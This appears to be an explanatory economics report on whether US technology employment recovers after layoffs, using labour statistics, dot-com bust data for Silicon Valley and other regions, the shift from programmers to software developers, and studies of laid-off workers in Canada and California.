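# Does technology hiring come back after layoffs? Past downturns and the evidence on jobs after automation

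## What would count as a rebound in technology hiring?

Technology companies in the United States have been through several rounds of mass layoffs, most famously after the dot-com boom of the late 1990s collapsed. The latest began in 2022, when companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic started to cut staff. By July 2026 employment in the sector was 4 per cent below its 2022 peak, according to Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, quoted by the trade news site Channel Dive (2026). After each round people ask whether the jobs will return, and AI systems that write software have made the question more pressing. Economists can look at what happened after earlier technology slumps, and at research on jobs and workers after machines have taken over part of the work.

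A "return" in hiring can mean several things. An industry may eventually employ as many people as it did before the layoffs, but in different jobs and cities, and without rehiring most of the people it laid off.

### Counting jobs, departures and vacancies

Headcount is the number of people on an employer's payroll at a given moment. It rises with hires, the people the employer takes on over a period, and falls with separations, the people who leave for any reason. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*, which explains the US government's monthly survey of about 21,000 workplaces, divides separations into three groups: quits; layoffs and discharges; and departures for other reasons, namely retirement, transfer to another site, disability and death. The second group is broader than the everyday meaning of "layoffs" because it includes people fired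 for cause and seasonal staff whose season has ended.

The change in headcount equals hires minus separations, and it is usually much smaller than either number. In October 2026, US employers made 5.4 million hires and recorded 5.2 million separations, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). Employment therefore rose by about 200,000.

Layoffs alone are therefore weak evidence about whether a firm is growing. For example, two hypothetical firms each lose 120 people in a year to resignation and retirement.

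| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount in January | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Resignations and retirements | −120 | −120 |
| Layoffs | 0 | −100 |
| Hires | +40 | +240 |
| Headcount in December | 920 | 1,020 |

Firm B grew, despite the bad headlines. Firm A shrank by 8 per cent without laying anyone off, by leaving 80 places empty, and two more years at the same rate would take it to about 780 employees. Economists call this attrition. It spares incumbents, the people already in the occupation, but harms entrants, the people who would have filled those 80 places. A count of layoffs doesn't show attrition, and neither does a count of separations unless it is compared with hires.

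The Bureau counts contract staff under the company that pays them, so a software firm that stops using 200 outside testers records no separations.

Vacancies are a different sort of number again. For the Bureau, a job opening is a specific position that somebody could start within 30 days and for which the employer is actively recruiting from outside. Openings are a stock, a snapshot on the last business day of the month, whereas hires and separations are flows that build up over the whole month, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics points out in its answers to common questions about the survey. Online job postings are looser than openings. CompTIA's *Technology sector adds jobs as employer demand for tech talent remains strong* (2026) put active US technology postings in July at nearly 603,000, but employers had added only about 260,000 of those during the month and the rest were left over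 from earlier ones. (CompTIA sells training and certificates to people who want technology jobs, and its headlines lean to the cheerful side.)

Postings can also rise while jobs disappear. Technology postings rose 13 per cent between December 2025 and January 2026, but the technology industry lost an estimated 20,155 jobs in January, according to CompTIA's *Job postings for future hiring a positive* (2026). A posting is at best a sign of future hiring, and some postings never lead to a hire.

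Subtracting announced hires from announced layoffs doesn't give the net change in jobs, because companies often announce large cuts and rarely announce ordinary recruitment. By August 2026, technology companies had announced more than 155,000 job cuts and just over 19,000 hires for the year, according to a tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Channel Dive reported.

### Technology firms and technical work

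"Tech jobs" can mean all jobs at technology companies, including those of lawyers and receptionists, or technology occupations, which are technical jobs at any employer, such as a programming job at a hospital. The two groups overlap. CompTIA's *Latest employment data reflects drag on tech hiring* estimates that in the United States in late 2025, technology companies employed about 5.3 million people and about 6.6 million people worked in technology occupations.

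Around two-thirds of American technical workers seem to have employers outside the technology industry. CompTIA's *Key employment metrics, market insights and the impact of AI revealed* (2026) puts "net tech employment", which combines technical workers in all industries with the business staff of technology companies, at roughly 9.6 million at the start of 2026. Subtracting the 6.6 million technical workers leaves about 3 million business staff, so only about 2.3 million of the technology companies' 5.3 million employees do technical work. That leaves about 4.3 million technical workers in other industries. The estimate is rough because the figures come from separate releases.

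Employment in the technology industry and employment in technology occupations can therefore move in opposite directions. If a software company lays off recruiters and sales staff while a bank hires developers, the industry shrinks and the occupation grows. If the bank then closes its own computer room and rents capacity from a cloud provider, jobs move into the industry, but the number of technical workers may hardly change. CompTIA estimated that the technology sector gained about 3,700 jobs in July 2026 while technology occupations lost 26,000. In August, the sector lost about 14,700 jobs while technology occupations gained 86,000 across the economy. *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (CompTIA, 2026), published in early December, again reported a shrinking sector and growing technology occupations.

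A single month of these figures is weak evidence. CompTIA warns that monthly occupation figures are volatile, and its late-2025 release showed technology occupations falling by 134,000, which would be 2 per cent of all technical workers in one month. A change that large is probably mostly noise.

A claim that technology jobs have or have not recovered is also hard to interpret without knowing which industries it counts. *High-tech industries* (2018), by Brian Roberts and Michael Wolf of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, counts an industry as high-tech if the share of its jobs held by scientists, engineers, computer specialists and similar workers is at least two and a half times the average, with separate thresholds for goods and services. This definition covers 27 industries, which had 14.5 million jobs in 2016. They include oil and gas extraction and most of the federal government, and only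 about a third of the jobs are in computing, engineering or science. An earlier rule, described in the bureau's *High-technology employment* (2005), required only twice the average share. In 2002, high-tech industries made up 11 per cent of US employment under the earlier rule and 9.6 per cent under the newer one.

### Four tests of recovery

Suppose a country has 1,000 technology jobs and a downturn removes 100 of them, all held by software testers in one city. Five years later the country has 1,000 technology jobs again, but the 100 new ones are for data-centre technicians and AI engineers in two other cities. Of the 100 testers, 20 have similar work at similar pay, 50 work for less, and 30 have retired or are out of work.

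| Test | What must be true | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Job count | Employment is back to its old level | Passes |
| Trend | Employment is where the earlier growth would have taken it | Depends on the trend |
| Same work, same place | The kinds of jobs that disappeared are back where they were | Fails |
| Same people | Those who lost jobs have work at comparable pay | Fails for 80 of 100 |

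Newspapers mostly use the job count, which is the easiest test to check and usually the easiest to pass. The trend test is harder to apply because someone has to choose the trend. If technology employment had been growing by 3 per cent a year, five years at that rate would have brought the country to 1,159 jobs, 159 more than it has. But growth tends to be fastest just before a crash, so projecting a bubble forward sets a level that employment may never reach. The industry's share of all jobs is a steadier measure. High-tech industries did not pass their 2000 job total until 2013, according to Roberts and Wolf's figures, and in 2016 their share of employment was still slightly below its 2000 level.

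The main American source for the same-people test is a survey of displaced workers. The official count covers people aged 20 and over who had held their job for at least three years and lost or left it because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the post, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). The Bureau's *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports that 3.3 million people across all industries met this definition between 2023 and 2025, and that 66.1 per cent of them had work in January 2026.

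The test also covers pay. Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors* reports that, among displaced workers who went from one full-time job to another and reported their pay, about 49 per cent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 per cent two years earlier. Combined with the share who had work, the 49 per cent figure suggests that perhaps a third of displaced workers pass the test in full. This estimate is loose because some lost their jobs only weeks before the survey, and the pay figure leaves out anyone who moved to part-time work. For technology, the three-year rule is a bigger problem because it excludes people hired in the boom of 2021 and laid off in 2023.

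### Cyclical and structural decline

A cyclical fall in labour demand reverses when spending recovers, while a structural fall persists because the work is now done differently or somewhere else. Most recessions involve both, so the practical question is how much of the fall is due to each.

*Has Structural Change Contributed to a Jobless Recovery?* (Groshen and Potter, 2003), a short article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the model for this kind of diagnosis. Groshen and Potter wanted to explain why payrolls kept falling after the recession officially ended in November 2001, even though output had risen 4.5 per cent from its low by mid-2003. They hypothesised that the lost jobs were gone for good, so employment could grow only as employers created new positions elsewhere, which is slower and riskier than calling people back to old ones.

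Groshen and Potter's first piece of evidence was the type of layoff. In a temporary layoff, both sides expect the worker to return; a permanent one ends the relationship. In the four recessions before 1990, temporary layoffs added a good deal to unemployment as it rose, then fell sharply. They hardly mattered in the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001. This pattern is consistent with structural change, but Groshen and Potter said it was not proof and offered another explanation. Union contracts, which often require temporary layoffs when work is slack, covered 34 per cent of private non-farm workers in 1956 and 9.4 per cent in 2002. Employers had also turned to agency staff, whom they could drop when demand fell. If firms have simply stopped using temporary layoffs, a permanent layoff is no longer good evidence of why the job went.

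Groshen and Potter's other evidence was movement between industries. They compared job growth in about seventy industries during each recession with growth in the following twelve months, measuring both against the average for all industries. They classed an industry as cyclical if it lost ground and then regained it, or the reverse, and as structural if it moved the same way in both periods. Structural industries held about half of all employment in the mid-1970s and early 1980s, 57 per cent in the early 1990s and 79 per cent in 2001.

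Four months later, Rissman (2003), an economist at the Chicago Fed, reached the opposite conclusion about the same recovery in *Can Sectoral Labor Reallocation Explain the Jobless Recovery?* Using data going back to 1954, Rissman split each industry's growth, relative to total employment, into a long-run trend, a response to the business cycle and a leftover shock, and counted only the leftover shock as a structural shift. For the recent period, these shocks were neither large by historical standards nor statistically significant, and Rissman concluded that whatever was holding back hiring affected the whole economy.

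The two analyses disagree largely because they were set up differently. Rissman used nine broad sectors. A sector as wide as "services" can contain both shrinking computer consultancies and growing hospitals, and a shift of jobs from one to the other doesn't show up in the data, as Rissman partly concedes in a footnote. Rissman also counted steady long-run decline as part of the trend, while Groshen and Potter would call it structural. Their method can instead overstate structural change, because an industry that recovers in its second year looks structural if the analysis covers only the first twelve months. They acknowledged in a note that only time would show whether the losses were lasting or employment was just adjusting more slowly than usual.

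Vacancies can also help distinguish an ordinary slump from a mismatch between workers and jobs. In an ordinary slump, vacancies fall as unemployment rises. If both are high, the open jobs probably need skills the unemployed lack or are in places where the unemployed do not live. In 2002 layoffs, vacancies and new jobs all declined slightly. Groshen and Potter inferred that the problem was weak job creation more than widespread job destruction, but falling vacancies would fit a cyclical slump just as well. The job openings rate measures openings as a share of all filled and unfilled jobs. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that this rate fell from 7.5 per cent in March 2022 to 4 per cent in December 2025 and was back at 4.6 per cent in October 2026. Hiring held steady that October, so employers may have been about to hire, or they may have been failing to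 find the people they wanted.

Pay should also help distinguish a lasting fall in demand for a skill, which ought to lower pay for that skill relative to others, from a general slump, which restrains pay everywhere. But employers avoid cutting wages, so pay reacts late. Average pay can even rise in a bad year if companies lay off junior staff first. After 2001, real wages grew by about 2 per cent a year while payrolls shrank.

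An industry can be in structural decline for reasons other than automation. Seven of the eighteen industries that grew fastest in the 1990s were in structural decline by 2003, and Groshen and Potter thought overinvestment during the boom might be a key reason. Automation also does not always reduce the total number of jobs, because lower costs and new tasks can raise demand for workers again.

### Separating one cause from the rest

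Economists usually estimate how much of a fall in hiring is due to one cause with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in people, firms or places that the cause affected with the change in similar ones that it did not. Suppose yearly hires drop from 1,000 to 700 in occupations with high AI exposure, meaning that current AI could do or speed up much of the work, and from 1,000 to 850 in similar occupations with low exposure. The second group stands in for what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of AI is the extra fall of 150, half of the total fall of 300.

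The estimate is valid only if hiring in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. Researchers check whether it did in earlier years, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it. If interest rates rose at the same time and hurt software firms more than others, the estimated effect of AI will include the effect of interest rates. AI may also affect the comparison group, for instance when programmers who can't find work apply for less exposed jobs and employers there hire more people than they otherwise would. Effects that are equal in both groups cancel out, so a technology that reduced hiring by the same amount everywhere would have an estimated effect of zero.

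The same reasoning applies to the pay of people who lose their jobs. Suppose a worker earned $100,000 before a layoff and earns $95,000 five years later, while the pay of similar colleagues who kept their jobs rose from $100,000 to $115,000. The better estimate of the worker's loss is the $20,000 gap with those colleagues, not the $5,000 drop from the worker's old salary.

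## Did technology jobs come back after the dot-com bust?

Some technology jobs came back after the dot-com bust. By 2007 more Americans worked in computer occupations than at the height of the boom, and employment at computer services firms had also passed its old peak. But in 2008 Silicon Valley still had about 108,000 fewer high-tech jobs than during the boom, and American factories making computers, chips and communications equipment employed 40 to 50 per cent fewer people in 2009 than in 2001.

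### Silicon Valley and the rest of the country

In *Crash and reboot* (2010), Bureau of Labor Statistics economists Mann and Luo followed jobs and pay in eleven high-tech industries from 2000 to 2008. They counted an industry as high-tech if technology-oriented workers held at least a quarter of its jobs, and defined Silicon Valley as six counties around San Francisco Bay.

| | 2000 | 2004 | 2008 | 2000–04 | 2004–08 | 2000–08 |
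|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech jobs, Silicon Valley | 544,387 | 403,994 | 435,958 | −25.8% | +7.9% | −19.9% |
| High-tech jobs, rest of US | 6,975,252 | 6,071,746 | 6,544,599 | −13.0% | +7.8% | −6.2% |
| All US jobs | 129,879,584 | 129,278,176 | 134,809,551 | −0.5% | +4.3% | +3.8% |

Employment in the Valley had fallen by 25.8 per cent by 2004, and it had to grow by about 35 per cent from that smaller base to regain its peak. It grew by 7.9 per cent, which restored about 32,000 of the 140,400 lost jobs. At that pace, a full recovery would have taken until about 2020. The rest of the country needed growth of only 15 per cent and achieved about half of that. Growth after 2004 was almost the same in both places, so the Valley's larger shortfall in 2008 came entirely from its deeper fall.

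The job losses also came late. The Nasdaq, a stock index that includes many technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and had lost more than half its value by December. Unemployment in Santa Clara County, the heart of the Valley, was still only 2.4 per cent that December, so in early 2001 technology workers seemed to have mostly escaped. Unemployment took another year to reach 7 per cent. About 60 per cent of the Valley's job losses came in 2002, after the national recession had ended, and employment kept falling until 2004.

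### Why the jobs went

Investors put about $65 billion of venture capital (money for young, risky companies) into Silicon Valley between 1995 and 2000, which was nearly a third of the national total. The Valley added about 172,000 high-tech jobs over the same period. When share prices collapsed, the funding shrank and many Internet start-ups failed.

Established companies lost customers for a different reason. Businesses had bought new equipment ahead of 1 January 2000 because they feared that older computers would misread the date, so they needed almost nothing more for some time afterwards. Orders for hardware fell, as did work for programmers and consultants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Slowdown in computer-services employment growth* (2002) likewise attributed weaker demand for computer consultants to the end of preparations for 2000 and the start of the downturn. Telecommunications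 companies merged and cut staff, and makers of communications equipment still had too much capacity in 2002, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Digital Economy 2003* (2003).

The recession of 2001 made businesses cut their technology budgets further. American makers of chips and computers lost sales to imports, and some Silicon Valley companies moved work to places with cheaper offices and housing.

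Nobody seems to have worked out how much each cause contributed. The Computing Research Association, which represents academic and industrial computing researchers, listed most of these causes along with the attacks of 11 September 2001, higher productivity and offshoring, and concluded that the effect of each was uncertain. Some of the causes were bound to pass, because recessions end and worn-out computers have to be replaced. But a chip factory that closes because imports are cheaper does not reopen when spending recovers, and venture funding was still far below its 2000 level in 2008.

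Profits recovered much sooner than headcount. Silicon Valley's 150 largest companies increased their profits by 170 per cent between 2003 and 2004, while employment was still at its low. Mann and Luo attribute the gap to automation and outsourcing, through which companies had learned to manage with fewer people. Employers put off hiring full-time staff until they had to, preferred highly skilled researchers when they did hire, and did much of their expansion in cheaper parts of the country. Mergers eliminated more jobs. The recovery may have been somewhat stronger than the figures suggest, since they leave out self-employed contractors.

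### What happened to pay

After inflation, average pay in the Valley's high-tech industries fell 15.8 per cent, from $120,064 in 2000 to $101,057 in 2004, and then rose 2.8 per cent to $103,850 in 2008. In the rest of the country, it fell only 1.2 per cent and then rose 2.5 per cent.

Those averages include stock options, which were worth a great deal in 2000 and often nothing two years later. In computer manufacturing, average pay in the Valley fell 44 per cent, from about $223,000 to $126,000, but ordinary salaries probably fell far less. Without that industry, the Valley's average pay fell about 9 per cent, rather than 15.8 per cent.

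Mann and Nunes (2009), in *After the Dot-Com Bubble*, reported that average high-tech pay in Silicon Valley rose by 36 per cent between 2001 and 2008, from $97,344. They did not adjust for inflation, and the rise would be smaller if measured from the boom's peak, because the highest pay had already gone by 2001. They also noted that the Valley had lost more middle-wage jobs than high-wage ones, which by itself raises the average. The 36 per cent rise is therefore weak evidence about the pay of people who lost their jobs.

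### Services returned and hardware did not

Employment in the Valley's high-tech service industries fell 23.2 per cent by 2004 and then grew 13.1 per cent. In high-tech manufacturing, it fell 29.3 per cent and then grew 0.2 per cent. The differences between individual industries were even larger.

| Change in jobs | Silicon Valley, 2000–04 | Silicon Valley, 2004–08 | Rest of US, 2000–04 | Rest of US, 2004–08 |
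|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems design | −28.4% | +27.5% | −11.4% | +26.6% |
| Software publishers | −5.7% | −1.3% | −12.0% | +12.7% |
| Internet, telecoms and data processing | −39.8% | +5.5% | −22.8% | −7.4% |
| Computer manufacturing | −34.3% | +11.9% | −25.7% | −18.5% |
| Semiconductors | −33.3% | −6.0% | −33.4% | −3.7% |
| Communications equipment | −43.4% | −0.7% | −40.8% | −13.7% |
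| Scientific research | +2.4% | +7.7% | +5.5% | +10.9% |
| Pharmaceuticals | +14.3% | +20.8% | +4.5% | 0.0% |

Computer systems design firms, which plan, build and run computer systems for other organisations, were the Valley's largest high-tech employer. By 2008 they had regained about 21,400 of the 30,900 jobs they had lost there. In the rest of the country, their employment was about 12 per cent above its 2000 level. Semiconductor and communications-equipment firms, by contrast, kept shrinking through four years of general economic growth.

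Groshen and Potter had left open whether such losses were permanent. Much of computer services later regained the jobs it had lost, but most of the jobs lost in hardware did not come back.

The Internet jobs that did come back were largely at different companies. Silicon Valley firms founded in 2000 in Internet services, telecommunications and data processing started with about 7,000 jobs, but the surviving firms had fewer than 1,200 in 2009, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Newer start-ups did the hiring after 2004.

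The Valley kept its lead in technology even as it lost jobs. In 2000, high-tech industries' share of jobs there was about three times their share nationally, and the ratio was nearly the same in 2008. For computer manufacturing, the ratio rose from 8.3 to 10.7, even though the industry lost more than a quarter of its jobs in the Valley.

### Other regions

SSTI, an American non-profit that follows regional technology policy, summarised a University of Illinois-Chicago study of seven metropolitan areas. Between March 2001 and April 2004, employment in information and communication technology fell by 49 per cent in San Francisco, 34 per cent in Boston, 33 per cent in San Jose, 30 per cent in Dallas, 26 per cent in Chicago, 11 per cent in Seattle and 2.5 per cent in Washington, D.C. Nationally, employment fell by 18.8 per cent, or 403,300 jobs, about half of them lost after the recession officially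 ended. An organisation of technology workers commissioned the study, but the timing of the job losses it reports matches Mann and Luo's findings.

Massachusetts resembled the Valley, with an even worse collapse in communications-equipment manufacturing. Gillham, Consedine and McSweeney (2011), in *High-tech Industries in Massachusetts*, found that the state lost 14.8 per cent of its high-tech jobs between 2001 and 2009, against 11.2 per cent nationally. Communications-equipment makers there cut their workforce from 15,535 to 3,354. Scientific research jobs grew by 32.5 per cent, but were unlikely to suit many laid-off assembly workers. The state's high-tech industries had not made up their losses when the next recession began in December 2007.

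Computer systems design, the industry that recovered best nationally, recovered unevenly across states. Massachusetts had 8.2 per cent fewer jobs in the industry in 2009 than in 2001, while the country had 10.5 per cent more. In New Jersey, the industry shrank from 61,400 jobs in 2000 to 50,800 in 2004 and was back to only 56,900 in 2006, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics and Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees*. In Massachusetts, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put the industry's employment at 73,500 in August 2025, roughly a fifth above its 2001 level, although the two figures come from different surveys. Nationally, the industry grew by more than four-fifths over the same period.

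In most of the places that lost heavily, the same work had not come back by 2008 or 2009. Even a strong local rebound could be partial. San Francisco County lost 41 per cent of its high-tech jobs by 2004, and four years of growth restored about two-fifths of the loss.

### When the national totals passed their peaks

The job-count test gives a better result for the country as a whole. Employment in computer systems design fell 13 per cent, from 1.304 million in 2001 to 1.130 million in 2003, and passed its old peak in 2007, when it reached 1.377 million, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Full-time and part-time employees*. These annual averages hide some of the drop. *New IT Consulting Jobs Grow Slightly, But Boom Times Are Long Gone*, an article in the technology trade magazine CRN, reported that employment in May 2004 was still almost 18 per cent below its March 2001 peak.

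Employment in technical occupations fell less and recovered sooner than employment in the technology industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* counted 2.93 million people in computer and mathematical occupations across all industries. The Bureau's *2002 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* showed 2.77 million, a fall of about 5 per cent. By the *May 2004 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, the number was back to 2.92 million, just below its 2000 level. A copy of the national table published by the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions gives 3.19 million for 2007. Most technical workers work outside the technology industry, and a hospital that postpones a new computer system still needs people to run the old one. However, the survey is poorly suited to measuring short slumps. In its present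 form it combines three years of responses, which smooths out sharp changes.

Roberts and Wolf's broader group of high-tech industries, which includes manufacturing, did not get there until 2013.

In the next recession, in 2008–09, computer systems design lost about 2 per cent of its jobs, falling from 1.451 million to 1.421 million, and it had regained them by 2010. According to Computerwoche, the industry group TechServe Alliance used a wider count of technology jobs and found a loss of nearly 200,000 by mid-2009, about 5 per cent of the 4 million peak, which the sector later made up.

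The regional pattern changed too. Roush (2010), citing a report by the trade association TechAmerica, wrote that the San Francisco Bay Area lost 16,100 high-tech jobs between 2008 and 2009, around 4 per cent. Detroit lost 16,700, around 15 per cent, and San Diego gained 500. The most likely reason for the milder slump is that this recession began in housing and finance. Technology firms lost customers, but they had not just come through a hiring bubble.

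#### The trend test

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* gives an index of employment in computer systems design since 1987, with 2017 set at 100.

Between 1987 and 1995, before the Internet boom, the index rose from 18.6 to 32.9, or about 7.4 per cent a year. Eight more years at that rate would have brought it to 58.4 in 2003. It was actually 58.6 that year, at the bottom of the slump. By this estimate, the industry ended up about where it would have been without the boom and the crash.

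Employment then fell behind its pre-boom path. By 2008 the index stood at 73.1, about 12 per cent below that path. If employment had kept growing at the boom-year rate of 14 per cent a year, the index would have reached about 184.

The Oregon Employment Department's *Computer Systems Design Industry* (2016) gives a more optimistic account. Oregon lost nearly 30 per cent of its jobs in the industry between 2001 and 2003, but the department writes that growth afterwards continued much as it had before the bubble, averaging 6 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015. The national index grew at almost the same average rate over those years, yet its growth slowed from about 11 per cent a year before 2000 to 2.5 per cent a year after. Oregon may have done better, but a 25-year average can't show whether it did.

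The result is similar for the eleven high-tech industries together, measured as a share of total employment. Their share of all American jobs fell from 5.8 per cent in 2000 to 5.0 per cent in 2004, then rose to 5.2 per cent in 2008. In Silicon Valley, it fell from 17.2 to 14.4 per cent, then rose to 14.8 per cent over the same years. The high-tech sector therefore failed the trend test both nationally and in Silicon Valley, even though computer services and technical occupations regained their earlier number of jobs.

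Computer systems design kept growing for more than another decade. The industry employed about 2.37 million people in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Computer Systems Design and Related Services*.

### Programmers and software developers

The total grew, but the kind of work changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* explains that, in the official classification, computer programmers write and test code from specifications that software developers write. Developers, whom the Bureau used to call software engineers, analyse what users need and design the software. The latest counts come from the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

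| Employed in the US | 2000 | May 2004 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 530,730 | 412,090 | 92,230 |
| Software engineers or developers | 639,250 | 743,910 | 1,687,890 |
| Both | 1,169,980 | 1,156,000 | 1,780,120 |

Between 2000 and 2004, the United States lost about 119,000 programming jobs but gained about 105,000 in software engineering, so the combined total fell by only about 14,000 during the bust. Programming jobs kept declining in both good and bad years, to 320,100 in 2011 and 247,690 in 2017, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By 2025, their number was 83 per cent below its 2000 level.

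Some of this reflects a change in job labels. If an employer makes a programmer responsible for design as well as coding, the survey may now count that person as a developer. The government has also changed the categories. Its 2018 classification lists software testers separately, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a combined figure of 1,406,870 developers and testers for 2019. Adding the 186,740 testers counted in 2025 to that year's developers gives a comparable total of about 1.87 million, a third higher than in 2019.

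The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time*, which is based on a survey of households, shows 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000 and 352,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure is nearly four times the employer survey's latest count, probably because people go on calling themselves programmers after their employers have started calling them something else. But the household count also fell by about half, so relabelling can't easily account for the whole decline.

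Programmers' relative pay also fell, from about 86 per cent of what software engineers earned in 2000 to 71 per cent of what developers earned in 2025. The gap could have widened because of a lasting fall in demand for coding to somebody else's design, or because the best-paid programmers tended to get the developer title, and both have probably happened.

The decline has recently drawn attention as a possible effect of AI. Rogelberg (2025), in *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted*, reported that there were fewer programmers than at any time since 1980 and linked the latest drop to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. But the household survey's count had already fallen to 422,000 in 2022, so nearly three-quarters of the fall between 2000 and 2024 came before ChatGPT could have had much effect. The count rose a little in 2025.

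The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the two occupations to keep diverging. It projects that jobs for developers and testers will grow by 10 per cent between 2025 and 2035. In an earlier round of projections, it expected programming jobs to fall by 6 per cent between 2024 and 2034.

### The offshoring that people feared

In the early 2000s many people expected programming jobs to move abroad, as manufacturing jobs had. Internet connections had become cheap, engineers in countries such as India earned far less than Americans, and code cost nothing to ship. If the strongest version of this forecast had been right, a recovery in software spending would have created jobs overseas but few in the United States.

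Technology jobs did come back after the dot-com bust. The United States had about 50 per cent more programmers and developers combined in 2025 than in 2000. Software engineering employment grew even between 2000 and 2004, when fear of lasting job losses was greatest. Software publishers outside Silicon Valley cut 12 per cent of their jobs in those years, then added nearly 13 per cent by 2008.

A narrower forecast, that companies would move routine coding abroad and keep design at home, fits the record much better. Programmers by definition work from written specifications, and that kind of work is the easiest to send to another country. Mann and Luo, citing a 2004 report by the American Electronics Association, wrote that offshoring appeared to have reduced lower-paid software publishing jobs in the United States while higher-paid ones increased. But better programming tools could also have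 reduced the need for routine coders, and the employment figures can't separate that effect from offshoring.

Old forecasts are hard to score because job categories change. *Evaluation of BLS employment, labor force and macroeconomic projections* (2015) describes how revised classifications hampered the Bureau's review of its projections for 2006, 2008 and 2010. A bigger difficulty is that job growth in the United States does not rule out job losses from offshoring. If American companies had been unable to hire abroad, they might have employed more programmers at home, or they might have found some software too expensive to write.

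## What became of the people caught in the dot-com boom and bust?

Many people who lost technology jobs in the bust did not return to the industry. In Canada, only about one in five of those who lost a technology job in 2001 and found another job was still in the sector two years later. People who kept their jobs did much better at first. But in France, young professionals who had joined the industry during the boom had slower pay growth over the next fifteen years than similar people who started elsewhere, even if they never changed employer.

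Industry averages can hide all of this. In Ottawa–Gatineau, the Canadian city with the largest share of its workers in technology, average technology pay rose from $73,600 in 2002 to $88,300 in 2003, after heavy job losses. This was probably because lower-paid factory jobs had dropped out of the average (Frenette, 2007, *Life after high tech*). Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out what happened to them.

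### What a layoff cost in Canada

Frenette, an economist at Statistics Canada, linked the tax records of a 10 per cent sample of the country's employees to the forms that employers must file when someone's earnings stop. The sample covers people aged 25 to 49. Frenette counted a layoff as permanent when an employer let someone go from their main job for lack of work and did not rehire them that year or the next.

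In Canada's computer and telecommunications industries, the permanent layoff rate rose from 2.1 per cent in 2000 to 5.3 per cent in 2001. In Ottawa–Gatineau, it rose from 2.2 to 10.9 per cent. Even there, about 89 of every 100 technology workers got through 2001 without a permanent layoff.

Layoffs rose more in technology manufacturing than in technology services. In *Life After the High-tech Downturn*, a longer paper on the same data, Frenette (2007) found that the layoff rate rose from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent in manufacturing and from 2.2 to 4.2 per cent in services. In Ottawa–Gatineau, the rate in technology manufacturing reached 16 per cent.

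To measure the cost of layoffs, Frenette compared people's annual earnings the year before a layoff and two years after it, and did the same for people who kept their jobs. The amounts below are in 2003 Canadian dollars.

| Industry and year of layoff | Change in earnings, laid off | Change in earnings, kept job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, 1992 | −$700 | +$4,600 | $5,300 |
| Technology, 1997 | +$6,500 | +$11,900 | $5,400 |
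| Technology, 2001 | −$7,900 | +$6,600 | $14,500 |
| Other manufacturing, 2001 | −$2,600 | +$1,500 | $4,100 |
| All other industries, 2001 | +$1,700 | +$3,400 | $1,700 |

A technology layoff in 2001 cost workers nearly three times as much as one in 1992, when the whole economy was weak. In technology manufacturing, laid-off workers lost $11,700 while their former colleagues gained $12,900, a gap of $24,600. Losses in technology services were much smaller and no worse than in the early 1990s.

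A general shortage of jobs can't explain these losses, since the rest of the Canadian economy was still growing. Most people who lost jobs outside manufacturing and technology in 2001 were earning more by 2003. Some of the technology workers had probably been earning boom-time pay that no other industry would match.

The $14,500 gap is still a rough estimate. It could be too high because the comparison group contains only people who held the same main job from 2000 to 2003, which leaves out anyone who lost a job in 2002. People in the comparison group therefore had unusually secure jobs, and a typical laid-off worker would probably not have done as well even without the layoff. Laid-off workers had also earned less to begin with, although Frenette found that the losses remained large after adjusting for earlier earnings. The estimate could also be too low, because it covers only people with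 earnings from an employer in 2003 and so omits those who were out of work all year.

About four in five of the laid-off technology workers who found another job found it outside the sector, most often in business services. The records identify the employer's industry but not the worker's occupation, so some of them may have been doing the same work as before.

About one in three of those who had lived in Canada's five main technology cities moved away, mostly to smaller places. In Ottawa–Gatineau, two in five left. Technology workers there had a wide choice of employers during the boom, but in 2001 most of those employers were cutting staff at the same time.

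### Who left technology in California

The Sphere Institute, a non-profit research group, tracked the quarterly payroll records of nearly a million workers in California over nine years. More than half of the people who worked for the state's technology companies in early 2000 had left the industry or no longer appeared in the state's records by the end of 2003, and the incomes of more than 40 per cent had fallen, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report *Toll of Tech Bust in California Has Been Severe, Survey Shows* (Thurm, 2004).

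The San Jose *Mercury News* reported that nearly a quarter of the workers had moved to jobs outside technology, and another 28 per cent no longer appeared on any Californian payroll. Matloff (2004) reprinted the figures in *finally, a truthful report out of Silicon Valley*, written for an email newsletter on offshoring.

The figures cover the whole state and everyone on a technology company's payroll, including accountants and assembly workers, so they don't support Matloff's conclusion that half of Silicon Valley's programmers and engineers were working outside their fields. The 28 per cent who disappeared from California's payroll data could also have been unemployed, self-employed or working in another state. The data don't show whether a missing programmer had taken a better job in Seattle or given up looking for work.

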